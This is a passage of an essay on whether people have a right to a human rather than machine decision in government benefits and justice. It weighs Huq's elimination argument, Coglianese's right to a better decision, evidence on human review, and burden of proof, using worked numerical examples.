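Versions of the right have spread beyond Europe. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China and the United States among those that have endorsed one. It examines three forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out and have a human decide from the start, and to exclude machines from some kinds of decision.

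From January 2027, Colorado will give consumers who get an adverse result a right to appeal by requesting human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). A right of appeal fits a prudential ground, because its main use is to correct mistakes, and it can be worth having even if the reviewer is less accurate than the model. Suppose that a model refuses 400 claims, 40 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do a quarter of the others, which makes 20 good appeals and 90 bad ones. An official who is right 80% of the time pays 16 of the good appeals and 18 of the bad ones. Total errors rise by two, but the exchange is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 12.5% worse than a wrongful payment.

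However, 24 people are still owed money, 20 of them because they never appealed. *The Law of Stop* distinguishes revisiting one decision from halting a model that makes systematic errors. If the model mishandles everyone who needs long rests, the claimant's successful appeal doesn't help the others.

An opt-out suits a moral ground better. If the state owes the claimant a human decision, she should be able to demand it before anything has gone wrong, and to waive it if she doesn't care. The White House proposed an opt-out in 2022, though only "where appropriate", as Cary Coglianese mentions in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

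But opting out of the model might become suspicious. Suppose the model pays 95% of eligible claimants and 5% of ineligible ones, while officials pay 80% and 20%. Eligible claimants who care only about the money should choose the model, and ineligible ones should choose an official and hope for a mistake. Officials would then see mostly bad claims and would soon learn to doubt every claimant, including those who simply wanted to talk to a person.

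Banning automated decisions takes the choice away from the claimant. A French law of 1978, for example, forbids courts to base decisions assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. Such a ban is hard to justify only by what the state owes the claimant, since she might prefer the machine. It makes more sense if the state owes the public something, such as a justice system that citizens run themselves. A ban can also be partial. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, describes a system that may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own.

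All three forms require someone to tell a human decision from a machine's. In Nevada, a referee signs a ruling that software has drafted. According to the conference paper, such mixtures are likely to blur the line further, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq points out that it was never very sharp. People chose the scoring model's data and threshold before the claimant applied, so its refusal involves human decisions too. On Huq's view, a demand for a human decision is a demand about *when* people take part.

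### Huq's argument by elimination

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none supports such a right. He limits the question to decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict usefully. Welfare and bail decisions qualify, but many trials don't.

Accuracy is the first ground he tests. Machines often make fewer mistakes overall, so people are more accurate only in some places and for the time being. He gives two American examples, one favouring people and the other machines. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a highly effective model that identified defective water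 pipes, and the people who took over had a far lower success rate.

Another argument for a human decision is that the person affected has an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons. Huq replies that officials carry out street stops, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases, usually without giving any reasons. He thinks a machine might protect dignity better, because an official who rapidly ranks a claimant is a powerful stranger examining her flaws, and may simply dislike her. He also suspects that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to our children, in which case the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

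That last reply is too hasty, because children can get used to things that wrong them. Huq's guess about their feelings is no more evidence against the right than our present feelings are evidence for it. The point about dignity is better, and people who have waited hours in a benefits office and then been disbelieved will recognise it. But it is as good a reason to let the claimant choose between a person and a machine as it is to give her a machine.

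His third ground concerns the quality of the process, meaning whether a machine can reason about a case and treat it individually. Huq doubts that machines are harder to understand than people, whose minds are also opaque, and he suggests that a machine's flaws may be easier for an agency to find and fix. Finally, he considers wider social effects, especially on who holds power. An individual right seems a poor remedy for these effects. If one claimant in fifty insists on an official, the minister who controls the model still controls the other forty-nine decisions.

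Huq would set the limits of automation by what prediction can do. He thinks governments shouldn't use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where a decision involves ethical or morally charged judgements. Everywhere else, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. In statistics, a calibrated model is one whose estimates match how often things happen, so about 8% of the claimants it scores at 0.08 turn out to be entitled. But if 40% of claimants are entitled, a model that scores everyone at 0.4 is perfectly calibrated and useless for telling them apart. Huq's standard is more demanding because it also includes due process, privacy and equality, and these requirements provide most of the protection.

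If machines shouldn't make morally charged judgements, people have to. For those judgements, this limit restores something close to the right to a human decision that the rest of the argument had undermined. The claimant's case may be one of them, because whether someone who can do any task but only three a day "cannot do" the others depends partly on whom the public ought to support. The technical limit is weaker now that language models can apply a vague standard.

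An argument by elimination also works only if its list is complete, and Huq's four headings were not designed to cover the value of a people governing itself. Even if each ground fails to justify a *general* right on its own, several together might justify a limited one.

### A right to a better decision

Coglianese endorses Huq's conclusion and restates it as a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He mentions eBay's fully automated tool for settling disputes, and says customers who use it are more inclined to come back than those who never had a dispute. That is encouraging, but eBay customers who dislike the tool can shop elsewhere, while a benefits claimant has only one agency to deal with.

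A right to a better decision is the prudential ground in legal form. It rests on the assumption that people are owed nothing beyond good results and perhaps some procedural virtues that a machine could also have.

It also has to specify whom the decider must be better for. Suppose that officials get 10% of claims wrong and the model gets 5% wrong, but that among the tenth of claimants whose condition comes and goes, as our claimant's does, officials are wrong about 15% and the model about 30%. She would get an official if the right were to whichever decider is better for her, but not if it were to whichever is better on average. So even this right would sometimes amount to a right to a human decision, at least until somebody improved the model.

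Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), is harsher about Article 22. He examines its purposes, which range from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to ensure that people are involved "before, after, and above the loop". In the benefits office, that could mean that people choose the model's aims, hear complaints about it and have the power to shut it down.

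Huq's claim and Adams-Prassl's would prove different things, because a right can fail either for lack of justification or because legislators drafted it badly and nobody enforced it. The right to a human decision is full of exceptions, and its predecessor had almost no practical effect, so it hasn't been tested much.

### Does human review work?

Any policy short of a complete ban on machines depends on people reviewing what the machines produce, or at least deciding well without them. In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. Worse, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because the agency can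 point to the person who is supposed to catch the faults.

This second problem fits Martin and Waldman's finding that human oversight made algorithms seem more legitimate even where serious errors were likely. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works.

Later work has mostly agreed with him. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), described many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems as overly optimistic. *AllotNet* leaves the final decision on aid to a human but does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

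A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. If that holds in government, human review helps most while machines perform poorly, and starts to do harm at about the point where they outperform the reviewers. The bail judges who overrode a risk tool and did worse than it were an early example.

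Reviewers may also change very little. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so for fewer than one person in a hundred. The software may have been nearly always right, or clerks may have been too busy or too nervous to disagree with it, and we can't tell which from this figure alone.

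An agency could test whether its reviewers really check decisions by slipping 100 files with deliberate errors into their queues and counting how many they catch. Catching 60 would show that the review is real, but if they catch only three, they are merely signing files, and the claimant's right to a human decision doesn't get her human judgement. It is odd that few rights to human review require such a test, since it would cost little compared with the reviewers' salaries.

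People who want a human decision for its own sake can accept the evidence that reviewers are bad at catching errors and still say that a reviewer ought to decide. But a reviewer who approves everything hasn't decided anything, so they don't get what they want either.

### The dilemma

The difficulty in defending a right to a human decision is more general than Article 22 or Huq's list. It can be put as an argument:

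1. A reason to prefer human decisions concerns either results or what people are owed whatever the results.
2. A reason that concerns results lapses when machines do better.
3. A reason that concerns what people are owed tends to condemn human institutions that nearly everyone accepts, or to be one that a machine could satisfy, or to be too weak to justify worse results.
4. So neither sort of reason is likely to secure a general and lasting right to a human decision.

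Premises 1 and 2 are both true by definition, but premise 2 leaves open when machines will do better, and on which results. The danger that a ruler will turn obedient machines against the public could remain even after every complaint about accuracy had been resolved, but it gives the claimant no right to have a person decide her case.

Premise 3 carries the argument, and it rests on experience with particular grounds. It is no proof that a better one doesn't exist.

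| What people might be owed | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| An account of how the decision came about | Juries don't give one |
| Consideration of their own circumstances | A language model can provide it |
| A decider whom the public has authorised | A legislature can authorise a machine |
| A judge who could be judged in the same way | Many accepted judges couldn't be |
| Reasons that a person holds, or a person's mercy | Only a person will do, but wrongful refusals may matter more |
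| A people that decides for itself | People must make the laws, but needn't decide each claim |

A critic can accept that her argument condemns existing institutions. Perhaps the rule-bound official does wrong the claimant, and most of us have got used to it. This is consistent, but it changes what she is asking for, because replacing the scoring model with that official would still leave the claimant wronged.

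Whether worse results outweigh a moral ground depends on how much worse they are. Suppose the benefit is worth £4,000 a year, and that officials wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants while the model refuses 3%. Choosing an official then costs an eligible claimant an average of £80 a year. She might well think a human decision is worth that. If officials wrongly refused 15%, it would cost her £480, and she might not. These averages understate the harm, because being left with no income is much more than fifty times as bad as losing 2% of it. But a moral ground that can be outweighed can still decide the matter when the machine is only slightly better.

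### Keeping the right to some domains

One response is to defend a narrower right instead of a general one. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, argues for a right that would safeguard fair trials. Criminal verdicts seem a promising case for such a right because they assign blame, and someone who demands human judges only for those verdicts doesn't have to object to automated decisions about benefits.

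Mistakes also matter most in criminal trials. Suppose that of 1,000 innocent defendants, juries would convict 30 and a machine would convict 10. A rule that only people may convict would then send 20 more innocent people to prison, and it would be hard to justify this to them as a form of respect. Letting defendants choose would avoid that, and many American defendants can already waive a jury. But guilty defendants would tend to prefer whichever option more often acquitted the guilty, so asking for a jury might come to be seen as a sign of guilt.

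The narrower right is more secure for decisions about ends, such as how generous a disability benefit should be. There is no outcome to check these decisions against, so a machine can't build up a better record that would outweigh whatever is owed to the people. But this leaves most of a benefits agency's daily work unprotected.

### Adding the reasons together

Perhaps several reasons that are too weak separately are strong enough together. Courts convict people on combined evidence when no single item would be enough. Huq rejects four reasons one at a time, which doesn't rule out that they suffice in combination.

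Suppose the model would prevent ten wrongful refusals in every thousand claims. A defender of officials might value the reasons a person holds as much as preventing four wrongful refusals, the chance of mercy as much as preventing three, and being judged by a fellow citizen as much as preventing four. These add up to eleven, which is more than the model's ten, so the defender would keep the officials.

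It is easy to double-count in this sum, because being heard, being respected and meeting a person overlap a good deal and should not all be counted at full value. The defender should also count only what a human *decision* adds when a machine decides but the claimant still meets a person. If she can talk to an official who adds facts to her file and can cancel her debts later, mercy no longer counts towards the sum, and the total falls to eight.

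Reasons that fail completely add nothing to the case, however many there are. Even if the combined reasons favoured officials, they would support only a policy of using officials for now. A right is supposed to withstand moderate gains from overriding it, but this one would disappear once the model prevented a few more mistakes.

### Being unsure

Someone who doubts the moral grounds might still hesitate to ignore them. If there is a one in five chance that claimants are owed a human decision, automating their claims risks wronging all of them.

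Let *p* be the chance that people are owed a human decision, and let *w* be how bad it is to deny them that, as a fraction of how bad a wrongful refusal is. If the model prevents ten wrongful refusals per thousand claims, the agency should keep its officials when 1,000*pw* is greater than ten. With *p* at 0.2, *w* must be greater than 0.05, so the agency should keep its officials even if being denied a human decision would be only a tenth as bad as being wrongly refused. The moral ground is surprisingly strong here because every claimant would suffer the wrong, while the model's extra accuracy helps only one in a hundred.

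But the doubt applies in both directions. People may also be owed freedom from dependence on an official's goodwill, as the villagers who preferred China's Health Code without officials might say. If that has a one in ten chance of being true, and violating it is a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal, it counts as much as another ten wrongful refusals per thousand, and *w* has to be greater than 0.1 for the officials to stay. The answer then depends on small differences between numbers that nobody knows how to estimate. Some philosophers would add that there is no common scale for comparing a wrong in one moral theory with a loss in another.

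Uncertainty is a better reason to keep the question open. An agency that thinks it might be wronging people should keep enough trained officials to return to human decisions.

### Who has to prove what?

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more firmly on a human in the loop as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Lawmakers seem to treat high stakes only as a reason to want evidence before changing anything, but high stakes are an equally good reason to replace a decision-maker who makes more mistakes.

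Huq puts the burden of proof on defenders of human judgement. Unless machine errors are harder to remedy than human ones, he sees "no reason to prefer the latter". That would be fair if only results mattered, but it requires defenders to establish a right, while advocates of machines need only show an improvement.

There is no general right to a machine decision either, judged by the test that advocates of machines set, and nobody has shown that machines should govern in general. The prudential case for machines fails wherever people do better, and the studies that favour machines mostly cover decisions with measurable outcomes. There are also moral grounds for machines, such as equal treatment and freedom from officials' whims. But a clerk following a chart would provide much of the equal treatment, and a strict ban on depending on anyone's discretion would rule out judges and juries as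 well as benefits officers.

An advocate who wants a language model to decide disability claims can meet a reasonable burden of proof with a randomised trial and a way to cancel the contract. An advocate who wants a machine to run the whole government has to show that it chooses good ends, that nobody can capture it and that later voters can remove it. Adelstein accepts much of this burden by setting six conditions, but an advocate must still show that they are met.

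The agency should usually have to produce the evidence, since it holds the files and the claimant has only her own file. It should have to do this for its human officials as much as for its software. Flint's residents would have been better served if the city had been required, before dropping the model, to show that people could find the bad pipes.

If officials and the model do equally well at the same cost, even a weak moral ground seems enough to favour the officials. But if an official's hour costs £40 and the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, giving each claimant that hour costs £4 million, which would pay a year's benefit to 1,000 people. Even when officials are as accurate as the model, then, a defender of the right has to explain why their time is a better use of the money.
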